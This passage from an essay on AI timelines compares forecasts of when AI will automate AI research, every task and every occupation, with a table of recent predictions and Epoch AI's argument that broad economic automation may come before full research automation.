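Small changes in wording can move a date by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beat humans at every task should be able to do every occupation too, and so the 69-year gap can't be a considered estimate of how long the last jobs will take to automate. People may think of more obstacles when they picture a whole occupation than when they picture a task, as Ho did when he looked past the main tasks of his own job.

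Older forecasts based on computing power have a similar problem. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. AI might have that impact while still mediocre at politics, which is Greenblatt's fallback argument. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model comes closer to measuring a tail, but only for AI research and chip development. It estimates how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of the tasks in those fields from AI that can do all of them. It originally predicted 2040, and newer data bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

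| Forecast | Date of forecast | What AI must do | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | April 2026 | Replace an AI company's coders; match top experts at virtually everything | Mid-2028; about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | April 2026 | The same two milestones | Mid-2030; about mid-2033 |
| Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Podcast | 2026 | Take over AI research; beat all humans on the job | 2030–31; about 2033 |
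| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 |

None of the dates in the table is quite a forecast for ASI. Matching top experts is easier than surpassing them by a wide margin, and the survey's questions include physical work. The newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates, but they come from people who work on AI and take fast progress seriously, so the table doesn't show what experts in general believe.

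### If AI masters other work first

All the gaps so far start from the automation of AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will probably automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. One reason is that developers would earn more from ordinary work, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

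Epoch also thinks that research jobs need an unusually wide range of skills. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks the O\*NET catalogue lists for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The rest involve laboratory work, complicated equipment, long projects or coordination with other people. Epoch argues that by the time AI could do all of this, it could do most other jobs as well.

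The example is less convincing for AI research. An AI researcher does nearly all of the job on a computer, and doesn't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. Epoch's points about long projects and coordination still apply, and they resemble Newman's objection that AI research contains many different activities.

If Epoch is right, the gap between AI taking over AI research and mastering every domain could be short even if superintelligence comes late. In the earlier example with 1,000 domains, suppose AI had already mastered 980 when it took over AI research. The last of the remaining 20 would take 3.6 years on average instead of 7.5, and possibly longer if those 20 were the hardest. Erdil could therefore also expect a short gap, and such a gap is not by itself evidence that superintelligence will come early.

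The essay on differential automation that Paleka posted also implies a short gap, since it predicts rapid progress on neglected work once companies have automated their own. But companies also train models in other skills to earn money, so AI could surpass people in some profitable jobs before it fully automates research. The automated researchers would then have fewer domains left to work on, but progress in the neglected ones would still depend on them.

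Epoch predicts that highly disruptive waves of automation will spread through the economy before AI greatly accelerates science and technology. But METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, while AI did poorly when Epoch tested it on work done by Epoch's staff. Together, these suggest that AI may accelerate research first. A twofold speed-up is still far from full automation, though, and AI could take over most office work before it can decide which large experiments to run.
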